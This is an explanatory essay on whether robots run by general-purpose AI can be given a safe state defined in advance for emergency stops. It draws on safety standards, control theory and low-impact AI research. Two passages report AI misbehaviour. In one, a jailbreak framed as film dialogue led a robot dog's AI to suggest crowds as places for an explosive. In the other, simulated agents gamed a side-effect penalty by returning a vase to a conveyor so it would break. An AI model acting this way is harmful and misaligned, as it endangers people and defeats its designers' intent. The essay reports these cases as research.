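# Whether a general-purpose AI controller can have a predefined safe state

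## Stopping a machine, and the argument that a general-purpose AI has no fixed safe state

In safety engineering, a safe state is a condition of a machine and its surroundings in which the risk is acceptably low and stays so for a stated time. Engineers usually define it before the machine leaves the factory, and for most machines it is power off. They then build a way to reach it that works whatever the machine is doing. Robots that run on general-purpose AI make this harder. Suppose a household robot is carrying a pan of hot oil from the hob to the sink, a child is standing beside its path, and a parent presses the stop button. If the motors lose power, the pan may drop. If the robot freezes, it holds hot oil next to the child for as long as its grip and battery last. Everyone wants the pan on a surface the child cannot reach and the hob turned off, but to achieve this the robot has to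 keep acting for some time after it has been told to stop.

Cases like this suggest a general argument that, for an AI that turns open-ended instructions into physical action, no stopping requirement written in advance can ensure a safe outcome. The argument challenges a long-established engineering approach, and it matters in practice because machine-safety standards and European law both contain such requirements.

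### How engineers make a machine stoppable

The work begins with a hazard analysis, which OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes in its technical manual for inspectors. A team writes down what the robot will do and every task people will do around it, even changing a lamp above it. The team then lists the hazards of each task, estimates the risks and chooses a measure to reduce each one. Two identical robots in the same plant need separate assessments because they may handle different parts or stand in different places, such as against a wall or beside a walkway.

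The analysis defines a safe state and the events that should send the machine there, such as a worker stepping inside the fence. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study from Siemens, divides the process of reaching that state into three steps. An emergency-stop button or a light curtain, which is a row of beams across an opening, detects the event. A fail-safe controller evaluates the signal. Two contactors, which are heavy-duty electrical switches, then cut the power to the motors. The program that plans the robot's movements is not involved in these steps, so a fault in it cannot block the stop.

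Engineers can calculate how often such a chain will fail dangerously because it has few parts and their failure rates are known. In the Siemens reference design that Ding and colleagues use, the evaluating link has a probability of dangerous failure of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 200 million hours. The calculation does not depend on the robot's task. The same two contactors can stop a welding arm or a packing arm, and nobody has to understand the task to interrupt it. This assumes that the machine coasts or brakes to a harmless standstill once the power is off, an assumption Ding and colleagues call "fail-passive".

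Cutting the power immediately is only one way to stop a machine. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. *Stop Categories*, a manual page from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, lists them as they apply to a real arm. The right-hand column below applies them to the robot in the kitchen.

| Stop category | What the machine does | The robot with the pan |
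|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | A two-legged robot falls over; on a wheeled one, any arm joint without a brake goes slack and the pan tips |
| 1 | Brakes under control, then loses power | The robot halts smoothly, and the same trouble follows a moment later |
| 2 | Brakes under control and keeps its power | The robot stands still, holding the oil beside the child |

Factories use category 2 stops where people come and go. In the monitored standstill that OSHA describes, the robot halts with its motors still powered when a worker enters the area, and sensors track the worker. Once the area is empty, the robot may resume work without anyone pressing a restart button. Any movement inside the area during the halt triggers a harder, immediate stop.

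Cutting the power to a legged robot is itself a hazard. Rainbow Robotics warns owners of one such robot in its *emergency stop procedures* that the legs do not lock when the power goes off, so the robot can still slide or roll on a slope or staircase. Ding and colleagues chose a balanced standstill as the safe state for a Unitree G1, a small humanoid. That state depends on the robot's own balancing software, and they found no certified way to get a walking robot into it.

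*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) defines two more terms for how a machine, in this case a car, behaves when something breaks. A system is fail-safe if it responds to a fault by giving up its function and moving to a well-defined safe condition. It is fail-operational if it continues its function safely and at full performance despite the fault. Either label holds only for a stated combination of faults. Electric steering with two motors can be fail-operational when one motor fails, provided the other is strong enough alone, but a single combination that the engineers didn't cover invalidates the label for the whole system. The robot with the pan fits neither description well, because it should give up its task but needs most of its abilities to do so safely.

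Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines sold there, stopping a machine safely can involve more than cutting its power. An emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and where necessary it must trigger protective movements. A machine may not drop a piece it is holding, even when the electricity fails. The regulation does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would prevent the special measures needed to deal with the danger. A manufacturer of presses or conveyors can work out what these provisions require before the sale, because it knows what the machines will be holding.

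### What a general-purpose controller is

A general-purpose controller is an AI system that turns open-ended instructions and sensor data into physical action across many tasks. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines a "generalist robot" in nearly the same terms, and its running example is a household machine that cooks, cleans and makes repairs.

One prominent way to build such a controller is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language. It outputs either motor commands or targets that a faster conventional controller converts into them. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, the model selects an action, the motors carry it out, and new measurements inform the next choice. Because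 a large network takes time to compute, a robot may carry out one run of actions while the network is still computing the next. Someone then has to decide when new images should override a movement already under way, and a stop command raises the same problem more acutely.

Developers train these networks on recordings of many robots doing many things. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of π0, which learned first from varied manipulation tasks on several kinds of robot body and then from a high-quality dataset, and could then fold laundry and assemble a box. Such a network contains no list of tasks that a safety team could go through line by line, as OSHA's manual does. The owner describes the task in a sentence after buying the robot.

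*What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), an article from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, describes AI-powered robots as already moving into homes, hospitals and warehouses. Ding and colleagues point to industrial pilots of humanoids from Agility, Figure and Apptronik, and note that no dedicated safety standard yet governs how a balancing humanoid must react to a stop command. The technology cannot yet be trusted with tasks such as handling hot oil near a child. Gao and colleagues list generalising to new conditions, reliably tracking the state of a task and recovering from errors among its open problems, and Sinha and colleagues deliberately discuss hypothetical robots instead of particular products.

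The change of setting matters as much as the change of software. Kojima and colleagues observe that pressing the emergency stop solves the problem in a factory or laboratory, because the fence has kept people and loose objects away. In a home or café, the people and objects around the robot still need looking after once it has stopped. Alexander Robey, one of the researchers in the GRASP Lab article, says that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough in the past because engineers could anticipate most of the risks.

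### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A useful stop must end in a safe state.
2. In open-ended physical work, which state is safe depends on the context.
3. Reaching that state often takes skilled action and an understanding of the context.
4. Only the controller that is being stopped, or something equally hard to trust, has that competence.
5. People call for a stop just when they distrust that controller.

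Conclusion: no stop requirement fixed in advance can assure a safe end.

The conclusion is that neither a manufacturer nor a regulator can guarantee beforehand that stopping a robot will end harmlessly. This could be true even if anyone can halt the robot by cutting the power and nearly every stop has ended harmlessly. Premise 2 by itself rules out only a single named state, such as power off. A manufacturer could respond with a rule that assigns a different state to each situation, or with a criterion that the final state must meet, and premises 3 to 5 are needed to address those responses. Premise 1 makes the conclusion important, because if a stop can be worth having without ending safely, the conclusion might be true but matter little. The section "What makes a state safe, and what it means to fix it in advance" defines the terms used here.

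The EU's AI Act supports premise 1 by asking for a stop procedure that lets a high-risk system "come to a halt in a safe state". *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems in continuous compliance, treats this phrase as a design requirement. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) applies a similar test to completed tasks. According to that paper, a robot can finish its task and still leave a person, an appliance or an object in danger, so safety must be checked again at the end. A robot that stops halfway is more likely to leave something undone, such as turning off a hob. The rival view, that a stop need only leave things better than carrying on would have, is the subject of "Whether the stopped state must be safe, or only safer than carrying on".

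The sources offer many small examples for premise 2. In the GRASP Lab article's example, pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto a hand is not. Sinha and colleagues mention a robot that turns off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance. This example bears directly on stopping, because the classical method treats switching things off as harmless. Sinha and colleagues hold that nobody can list the long tail of such common-sense constraints. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) and *LEASH* (2026) both attribute the difficulty to the way established robot safety methods work on hazards that someone has specified beforehand, typically as limits on position, speed or force. In an example from *LEASH*, a robot arm can respect all of those limits and still set an electronic device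 down in water. Most of these examples concern what a robot does while it works. The section "Whether one safe state can serve open-ended tasks" examines whether they also apply to the state in which it stops.

The kitchen example shows Premise 3 most clearly. To put the pan down, the robot must find a surface that is flat, clear, heat-proof and out of the child's reach, get there without passing the oil over the child, keep the pan level on the way, and be sure that it rests on something before letting go. Gao and colleagues point out that a closed gripper does not by itself confirm a secure grasp, so even the grip is uncertain. A humanoid must also stay upright. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore replaces the power cut with a fallback controller, a separate program that takes over on the stop command, keeps the robot balanced, manages its contacts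 with the world and brings it to a safe final posture. *ARC-2* describes a similar sequence for a robot that lifts patients. The robot first returns the patient to a supported position, or sets its load down at the nearest safe point, and only then gives up further control. The same protocol reserves an immediate power cut for breaches of its hardest limits, whatever the robot is holding. "Why reaching a safe state can take skill" discusses how much skill a stop takes, and for which machines.

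Engineers can trust a contactor because it needs no understanding of the task. According to premise 4, nothing so simple can put down the pan. Whatever takes over has to recognise the child, the oil and the worktop, and may need information about what happened earlier. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a container whose lid the robot loosened some steps before, which makes certain grips unsafe. A fallback that starts only when the robot is stopped has no record of this unless it gets one from the main controller, which is the component in doubt. Sinha and colleagues expect that automatic safeguards for generalist robots may themselves have to be "safety generalists", with an understanding as broad as the robot's. If so, anyone who doubts the robot has similar grounds to doubt the safeguard. The premise fails if a much simpler program is good enough, or if a person can take over remotely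 in time.

Premise 5 concerns when people press the button. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* lists human intrusion, system-level anomalies, communication failures and direct intervention by an operator as occasions for an emergency stop. An anomaly is a reason to distrust the controller, and so is strange behaviour that leads an operator to intervene. A visitor walking into the room is not, and a lost radio link is a reason to distrust the link rather than the controller. The argument needs premises 4 and 5 to hold of the same stop, so "Whether the stop depends on the competence that is distrusted" tests them together.

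The section "Ways to prepare the stop before it is needed" tests premise 4 a second time. If the robot or its maker works out how to end a task safely before anything goes wrong, and keeps that plan ready, it may have used the necessary competence while people still had reason to trust that competence. The section "What a law can require in advance" discusses the conclusion as a claim about rules.

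## What makes a state safe, and what it means to fix it in advance

Some engineers use "safe state" to mean a setting of a device, such as a motor without power, while others mean a condition of the whole scene around the machine. In work on automated cars, the term sometimes means the least bad stop available. When a robot loses power and drops hot oil, its motors may be in a safe state, but the kitchen is not. The argument therefore has to be tested against a stated meaning.

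### What engineers mean by a safe state

Stolte and colleagues collected definitions from the car industry, computing, nuclear power and spaceflight, and found contradictions among them. One disagreement is about what has to be in the safe state. Most of the automotive definitions describe a condition of the component or subsystem under study, but Hermann Kopetz, a real-time computing specialist they cite, holds that the safe state belongs to the controlled object and not to the computer that controls it. For example, if a railway signalling computer fails, all signals can turn red, and the safe state is the trains standing still, whatever condition the computer is in. For the robot in the kitchen, the controlled object includes at least the arm and the pan, so "motors off" is only a setting that may or may not produce a safe state.

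The definitions also differ in how much they allow for circumstances. According to Stolte and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls a component fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. Mogens Blanke and co-authors, who work on fault-tolerant control, also judge the condition a system ends up in after a failure by the circumstances. Premise 2 of the argument, that the safe state depends on context, is therefore older than general-purpose AI. A nuclear engineer accepts that a valve's safe state depends on context, but can list the failures and situations the valve must handle.

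Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one "in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and they assume a threshold below which people accept it. The machine doesn't have to be stopped, so a car driving normally should also be in a safe state. Whether a state is safe also depends on which harms count. ISO 26262, the car-safety standard they build on, counts only injury and damage to people's health, so by that measure a robot that drops a pan in an empty kitchen and ruins the floor has done no harm.

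The definition also makes a part's safety depend on what surrounds it. In the two-motor steering system, for example, a failed motor can safely stop producing torque only if the other motor can take over. Similarly, a car that pulls over after a fault may rely on other drivers to adapt.

A minimal risk condition, the stable stopped condition that an automated car aims for when it can no longer drive, may not meet this definition of a safe state. Among the standards documents that Stolte and colleagues compare, a draft of ISO 21448 equates the two, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes them. Stolte and colleagues also distinguish them, because the car may stop where the risk exceeds the accepted level. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe the minimal risk condition as the state with the least risk in the current situation. A car with failing steering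 may have no better option than to stop in a motorway lane, which they say people do not usually consider safe. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) traces the concept to an assumption that less motion means less risk.

The difference affects what the argument can prove. There is always a state that meets a requirement to minimize risk, however bad that state is, but there may be none that meets a requirement to keep risk below a threshold. The argument is about thresholds, so in this section "safe" means below a risk threshold unless it says otherwise.

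### The formal account

Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, defines safety more exactly than a risk threshold, which does not specify which positions and speeds are safe. It usually begins with collisions. Steven LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. The vehicle has not hit anything yet, but no braking or steering can prevent a collision. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. The set of these states is nearly the same as the set of collisions at low speeds and grows dramatically as speed rises.

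A set of states is called a controlled invariant set if, from every state in it, the machine can follow at least one trajectory that never leaves the set. If the set contains no collisions, a machine inside it can stay safe forever by choosing the right actions.

Standing still is not always a safe state. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) considers a robot moving along a line at speed v, with a maximum acceleration or braking rate a. If a fixed object lies ahead, the robot needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If the object is approaching at speed w, it will hit a robot that only stops. The robot has to stop and then reverse until it is moving away at least as fast as the object, which requires a distance of (v + w)²/2a. With both speeds at 1 m/s and a at 1 m/s², the required distance rises from 0.5 m to 2 m.

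Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, turn this idea into a recursive definition. A state is safe if a collision-free trajectory leads from it to another safe state. Let F(t) be the states in which the car touches nothing at time t, allowing for every motion that the other road users are assumed able to make. The invariably safe set S(t) is then:

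S(t) = { x in F(t) : a car that starts from x under control law Φ is in F(τ) at every later time τ }

The control law Φ is the rule that turns the car's current state into steering and braking. To compute the set, Pek and Althoff need one state they already know to be safe. They start with a car standing still in a permitted area behind a stopped vehicle and work backwards in small time steps. Each step adds the states from which the car can reach the existing set without a collision.

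One of their simulations shows why a plan needs a safe end as well as a safe course. They planned two ways for a car to overtake another on a city street. Both took 3.5 seconds and avoided collisions. The first ended 37.2 m along the road at 10.3 m/s, and the second at 39.9 m and 11.1 m/s. Only the first ended in the safe set. After the second, if the vehicle ahead braked, the car could no longer stop without hitting it. Computing the set and checking the end state took under 0.3 milliseconds.

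In *Reaching Safe States in Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Gleirscher and Kugele treat defining the safe states and finding strategies to reach them as two tasks. The argument also separates them, with the choice of state in premise 2 and the skill of reaching it in premise 3. The two are hard to separate under the recursive definition, because a moving machine is in a safe state only if it can reach another safe state from there. The stoppable states of humanoids, discussed in "Why reaching a safe state can take skill", apply a similar idea to a robot that has to keep its balance.

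### What the safety of a state depends on

Because the control law is part of the definition, the same position and speed can be safe for one controller and unsafe for another. Pek and Althoff's formula for the safe distance to the car ahead makes this easy to calculate. On a straight road it is:

distance = v²/2a − u²/2b + δv

Here v is the car's own speed and a its braking rate, u and b are the same quantities for the car ahead, and δ is the reaction time. The first term is the car's stopping distance, the second is the stopping distance of the car ahead, and the third is how far the car travels before its brakes act. For a car at 15 m/s behind one at 10 m/s, with both able to brake at 8 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the formula gives 14.1 − 6.3 + 4.5 = 12.3 m.

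The table repeats the calculation with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 12.3 m |
| The car behind can brake at only 4 m/s² | 26.4 m |
| The car behind takes 1 second to react | 22.8 m |
| The car ahead hits an obstacle and stops dead | 18.6 m |

A car following another at 15 m is in a safe state only under the original assumptions. The same state is unsafe if the car has weaker brakes or slower reactions, or if we assume less favourable behaviour from the car ahead. After a stop command, the fallback controller drives the car, so safety depends on what that controller can do. A state that is safe under the main controller can therefore become unsafe when someone stops that controller.

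In Pek and Althoff's motorway example, whether a state is safe depends on which manoeuvres the car can use. A car is travelling at 20 m/s when another, at 13.5 m/s, moves into its lane 15 m ahead. If the other car then brakes hard, the first would need a gap of 19.6 m to avoid a collision by braking alone, so a fallback that could only brake would be too late. Pek and Althoff still count the state as safe, because the car can swerve into the left lane if it begins within 0.15 seconds. If an obstacle blocks that lane, the state is safe only if the car may use the shoulder.

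Engineers disagree about who or what should carry out such a manoeuvre. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) compares three approaches. ISO 21448 doesn't specify, ISO/TR 4804 assigns the task to the automated driving system itself, and the engineer Stefan Ackermann assigns it to a separate system. Because these controllers may have different abilities, a claim that the car is in a safe state is incomplete unless it specifies which one is in control.

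The assumptions about other people matter just as much. Nothing physical protects a car standing behind a stopped vehicle from a lorry approaching from the rear. Pek and Althoff treat this state as safe, citing the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and assume that drivers keep the safe distance traffic rules require. They also assume that nobody reverses in a lane or speeds up while being overtaken. If drivers break one of these assumptions, the areas they might occupy grow and the safe set shrinks. Pek and Althoff note that the self-driving car is not accountable if a driver breaks the rules and hits it.

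Pek and Althoff's safe state is therefore partly a legal notion. A car stopped lawfully at the end of a queue, on a road where drivers often run into queues, would be in a safe state by their definition, but the risk might still exceed the threshold in Stolte and colleagues' definition. Pek and Althoff also leave out software errors and assume enough duplicate hardware to ignore hardware faults. Such faults are among the usual reasons for stopping a machine.

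In a 2007 paper, Fraichard examined the collision avoidance of museum tour-guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had operated in crowds. Each system ignored something needed to guarantee that it would avoid collisions, such as the future movement of the people around it. The robots had still run without any noticeable collision problems, but Fraichard conjectured that this was only because people got out of their way. No treaty governs how people move around a kitchen, and a small child may not get out of the way of a robot carrying oil, as a parent might.

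Fraichard (2015) explains in *Motion Safety with People* that without assumptions about how people will move, a robot has to treat a growing region as possibly occupied. Eventually this region covers the whole environment, and every state becomes an inevitable collision state. Absolute safety from collisions therefore cannot be guaranteed for any robot among people, even one with a single fixed task. If premise 1 required absolute safety, the argument would prove too much, since it would apply equally to a simple delivery trolley. Fraichard's alternative is "passive motion safety", a weaker property that engineers can guarantee. It means that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. This may be adequate for a trolley, but it is much less reassuring for a robot holding hot oil, which could burn someone even if the robot is at rest.

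Engineers could apply the same mathematics to more than collisions by replacing F(t) with any set of acceptable conditions, for example that the pan is level, the hob is off and the child is out of reach. They would then have to list those conditions, give the robot sensors that can detect them and predict how its actions will change them. For driving, Pek and Althoff need only the positions and speeds of vehicles, the layout of the lanes and a few traffic rules.

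### How long a state stays safe

The formal definitions require a state to stay safe forever, and no battery-powered robot has such a state. Nuclear engineers make a more practical distinction between a controlled state and a safe state. The IAEA glossary defines a "controlled state" as one that operators can maintain, after a disturbance or accident, for long enough to reach a safe state. In the safe state, the reactor is subcritical, meaning its chain reaction cannot sustain itself, and its basic safety functions can remain stable for a long time. The distinction is useful because a reactor still needs cooling after its chain reaction has stopped.

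A stopped car can be in a similar intermediate position. The hard shoulder usually carries the least risk of any stopping place on a motorway, according to Kröger and Brettin, but it may not stay safe as traffic changes. They recommend ending such a stop as quickly as possible. However, EU rules allow the car to drive on only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop has gone. If the cause remains, someone has to arrange to have the car removed, and the stop has to stay tolerable until then.

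Suppose the robot in the kitchen freezes with a firm grip on the pan and enough charge for half an hour. If an adult in the room can take the pan within a minute, this resembles the IAEA's controlled state. If the child is alone with the robot, it does not, because there is no next step that leads to a safe state. The robot's posture is the same in both cases, so a useful description of a safe state also includes how long it lasts and, if that time is short, who or what will take over before it ends. The fallback can do less if help is always close.

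### Three senses of "predefined"

A manufacturer can predefine a single state, a rule or a criterion. A rule assigns a state to each kind of situation. Herold, Liebler and Winner, engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, say that an automated car's safe state depends on the driving situation and the type of road. The required state affects how the car is built, because a car that has to reach the hard shoulder after a fault needs working steering for longer than one that may stop in its lane. A criterion specifies what the final state has to achieve but leaves the choice of state open. Stolte and colleagues' "unreasonable risk" and the AI Act's "halt in a safe state" are both criteria.

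| What the manufacturer fixes | Example for a car | Example for a household robot | What remains to be done at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state | Stand still | Cut the power | Carry it out |
| A rule | On a motorway, stop on the shoulder; in town, stop at the kerb | If holding something hot, put it on the worktop; otherwise, lower the arms | Recognise the situation, then carry out the matching stop |
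| A criterion | Stop where the risk is acceptable | Leave nobody in the room at unreasonable risk | Judge which states qualify, then reach one |

The argument is strongest against a single fixed state, because that state can't be guaranteed safe if it is dangerous for even one task. Cutting the power and freezing are both dangerous when the task is carrying hot oil. Pek and Althoff's T-junction example suggests why a single safe state becomes harder to find as tasks are added. Until the car has decided whether to turn or go straight on, they count a state as safe only if it is safe for both routes. Each added possibility either shrinks this overlap or leaves it unchanged. "Whether one safe state can serve open-ended tasks" examines how much overlap remains in practice.

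A rule is meant to take context into account, so pointing out that safety depends on context does not refute it. A critic has to show that some situations will fall outside the rule or that the robot will confuse one situation with another. Kröger and Brettin's list of nearly thirty reasons why a privately owned automated car might have to make an emergency stop supports the first possibility. The reasons include flash ice, poor road markings and interference by passengers. Driving is a narrow task compared with housework, yet the list has an entry for situations that designers could not imagine or excluded as too improbable. Whoever writes a rule for a household robot will need a similar entry, and will have to decide what the robot does when it applies.

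A rule can be a formula instead of a list. The safe-distance formula covers every combination of speeds, including ones nobody has tested, and needs only a few measurements. Pek and Althoff started with the criterion that the car must be able to avoid collisions for ever, and turned it into a calculation that requires no judgement when it is used. They could do this because the lanes, braking limits and traffic rules settled most of what the criterion left open. Engineers may be able to do the same for parts of a household robot's work, such as keeping a load level, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether a worktop is out of a particular child's reach.

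Some instructions look like rules but require the controller to judge whether a criterion is met. The *ARC-2* protocol, for example, has a patient-lifting robot set its load down at the nearest safe point. The robot can find the nearest point by measuring, but it has to judge which points are safe.

The argument is weakest against an openly stated criterion, because the criterion stays the same even if a change of context means that a different state satisfies it. A critic therefore has to rely on premises 3 to 5 and show that nothing trustworthy can judge the situation and act on that judgement in time. This flexibility gives the manufacturer a weaker assurance, because fixing the criterion does not show that the robot will meet it. Even for cars this can be hard to show. In their example of an automated car, Stolte and colleagues assume a proof that the minimal risk condition is a safe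 state, and leave providing one, for a given set of operating limits, to further research.

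## Whether one safe state can serve open-ended tasks

The simplest way to predefine a stop is to choose one state for the robot's body and send the robot there whatever it is doing. There are four obvious candidates: the robot can lose power, freeze (hold its position and grip with the motors on), release whatever it is holding and then keep still, or retreat from people and objects without letting go. If premise 2 is right and the safe state depends on context, we should expect each to do harm in some ordinary task where another would not.

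### Four candidates

The table shows what each candidate does in four household tasks, for a robot without brakes in its joints.

| Task when the stop comes | Cut power | Freeze | Release | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding up a heavy shelf while a person screws it to the wall | Shelf falls | No harm | Shelf falls | Shelf falls |
| Ironing a shirt | Iron stays on the cloth | Iron stays on the cloth | Iron stays on the cloth | No harm |
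| Steadying a frail man as he stands up | He loses his support | No harm | He loses his support | Robot pulls him over |
| Handing a child a toy, with the child's finger caught in the gripper | Finger may stay trapped | Finger stays trapped | No harm | Robot drags the child's hand |

Every column contains a harmful outcome, so none of the four states is safe for all tasks. Better hardware changes some entries. With brakes in every joint and a gripper that locks, the robot would still hold the shelf up after a power cut, but only because cutting power would then have the same effect as freezing.

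Freezing does best in the table, but it has mechanical problems. Gao and colleagues point out that a legged robot frozen in mid-stride may fall. The right way to stop also depends on the load. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) describes an experiment with a fixed robot arm carrying liquid. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the stop took longer, 0.87 seconds, and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees.

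Releasing its grip is a poor default for a robot that spends much of its time carrying things, because it would drop whatever it was holding whenever it was stopped. *SafeCasa* (2026) examined simulated kitchen tasks performed by GR00T N1.5, a general-purpose robot model from Nvidia, and found that most of the unsafe runs involved a dropped object or a collision.

No fifth state could be safe for every task, because two tasks can require incompatible final states. If the robot is pressing an iron onto a shirt, its hand has to leave its position. If it is pressing a lid onto a pan of burning oil to smother the flames, its hand has to stay there. The arm's posture, the grip on the handle and the downward force can be identical in both cases. A rule for choosing the final state therefore cannot rely on the robot's joint angles, grip and forces alone, and also needs information about the object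 under the hand.

Premise 2 may sound broader than this result is. Each row of the table contains a harmless option, so a manufacturer could still write a rule that picks the right one of the four, provided the robot can tell the tasks apart.

### Hazards that depend on what things are

Sinha and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety, and the iron and the lid differ in which kind they involve. Physical safety means staying out of a set of unsafe physical states, such as collisions, falls and excessive forces. The mathematics of safe sets covers these hazards. Semantic safety means respecting common-sense constraints that depend on what objects are and what people do with them. For example, a robot should keep peanuts away from anyone allergic to them, cut up blueberries before a baby gets them, and never drape a blanket over a heater. To respect the last two constraints, it has to know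 that people eat blueberries and that heaters get hot, which it can't tell from the objects' shape and position.

Sinha and colleagues give two reasons why engineers cannot simply add these constraints to the existing methods. First, those methods need a state space, a fixed set of variables that describes everything relevant about a scene and how it changes, and it is extremely hard to define one that covers meanings as well as positions. Second, nobody can list the long tail of constraints. They also place hazards on a spectrum between the two kinds, where judgement depends more on context and harm tends to arrive later towards the semantic end.

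Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Beyond alignment*, the *Science Robotics* paper behind the GRASP Lab article. They conclude from research on how to deceive robots that AI-enabled robots need several layers of safeguards that take context into account. Co-author Fazl Barez (2026) adds in *AI robots can go rogue* that, in the article's hot-water example, the arm makes the same movement whether the water lands in the mug or on the hand. A robot therefore cannot refuse every request to pour, the way a chatbot can refuse every request for a bomb recipe.

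Barez nevertheless wants robots to have a physical emergency brake that works when the AI is wrong. This is consistent with the hot-water example if the brake is meant for cases where continuing would be much worse than stopping. In one of the team's tests, a request framed as film dialogue led the AI in a robot dog to pick out crowds as good places for an explosive. Almost any way of stopping that robot would be better than letting it continue.

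This argument is mainly about what a robot does, and it loses some of its force when applied to stopping. Most semantic constraints forbid an action, and a stopped robot takes no actions. If it freezes with the blueberries in its hand, it has not given them to the baby. The constraints that still matter are those that the scene already violates when the stop command arrives, or will violate if nobody intervenes. For example, if the robot has just laid a blanket on a heater, the blanket can heat up while the robot stays still and within every limit on position and force.

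*IS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that plan household tasks in simulation, helps show which constraints these are. It labels each safety principle by whether it applies before or after an action. For example, the planner has to meet a safety condition before placing a hot object on a countertop, while other principles apply after it has turned on a burner, run a tap or opened a refrigerator. Stopping rarely breaks a "before" principle, because the robot never takes the action. But an "after" principle creates a duty that lasts until the robot has carried it out, and stopping before then leaves the duty undone.

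Tests of safeguards can easily miss whether a robot leaves the scene safe. *EMBGuard* (2026), which develops a safeguard for robot planners, reports that the benchmark IS-Bench contains 161 scenarios with 388 distinct risks. Some of IS-Bench's safety conditions must hold before each action, and others only in the final state. EMBGuard's experiments use only the conditions that must hold before actions, so they do not check the final state.

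### Why automated trucks need only a short list

A safe state that varies with context need not be a serious problem if there are few contexts. In *Power Requirements for a Redundant Automated Steering System for Trucks*, Herold, Liebler and Winner worked out where an automated truck should stop if its steering partly fails. Among other requirements, the truck must be stationary, other drivers must be able to see it in time, nobody may pass it at a relative speed of 70 km/h or more, and it must not block a tunnel, bridge or junction. They applied these requirements to German roads and arrived at four cases.

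| Road | Safe state | How the truck gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway with a hard shoulder | Standing on the shoulder | Changes lanes, up to three times in the worst case |
| Urban motorway or large country road with emergency bays | Standing in a bay | Drives on to the next bay, at most about 1 km away |
| Country road with neither | Standing in a side road with slower traffic | Drives on to the next junction and turns off |
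| City street | Standing where it is | Brakes at once |

The list is short because engineers standardised the roads first. German construction guidelines specify where hard shoulders and emergency bays go and set a minimum bay size of 84 m by 3 m. A truck can tell which case applies from the road it is on. In every row, the vehicle ends up standing still, and only the place changes. In the kitchen, the state of the body also has to change, and no guideline specifies where a household must keep a clear, heat-proof surface. Barez draws the same contrast between roads, with their traffic laws and predictable geometry, and kitchens, schools and hospital rooms.

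Even so, the truck's list is incomplete. A truck that always brakes immediately on city streets will sometimes stop in the middle of a junction, which the study's own requirements forbid. Herold and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee they have covered every situation.

Their measurements also show the benefit of narrowing the task. On a 12-tonne test truck, a lane change took less than 75 watts of steering power, while turning off into a side road took between 150 and 300 watts. A truck that only uses motorways with hard shoulders can therefore use a much less powerful backup system. Similarly, a household robot that is not allowed to iron or cook would need fewer safe states, though it would also be less useful.

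### Doing nothing as the default

Of the four candidates, freezing and cutting the power come closest to doing nothing. Doing nothing is appealing as a universal default because a machine that does nothing would seem to add no new danger. Researchers in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, have also used this idea and tested it in some detail.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a powerful AI to pursue a narrow goal, such as filtering spam, without disturbing the rest of the world. They proposed that it should maximise

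U = u − μR

where u measures success at the goal, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. To measure a change one needs something to compare with. They chose the world in which the AI never starts running, and they assumed that such an AI has very little impact. This is a sensible assumption about a machine that nobody has switched on. It does not help with a machine that someone stops halfway, because by then the robot is already carrying the oil and the world in which a parent carried it instead is no longer available.

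Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, came closer to the question of stopping. At each step their simulated agent can take a "noop", an action with the same effect as being switched off for that step. They compared three baselines for the side-effect penalty: the agent's starting state, the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing since the start, and the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing in place of its latest action, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline.

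One experiment used a small grid world with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase broke if it reached the end, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. The baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. The vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. Several versions of the agent therefore took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. With the stepwise baseline, none of the tested versions did this.

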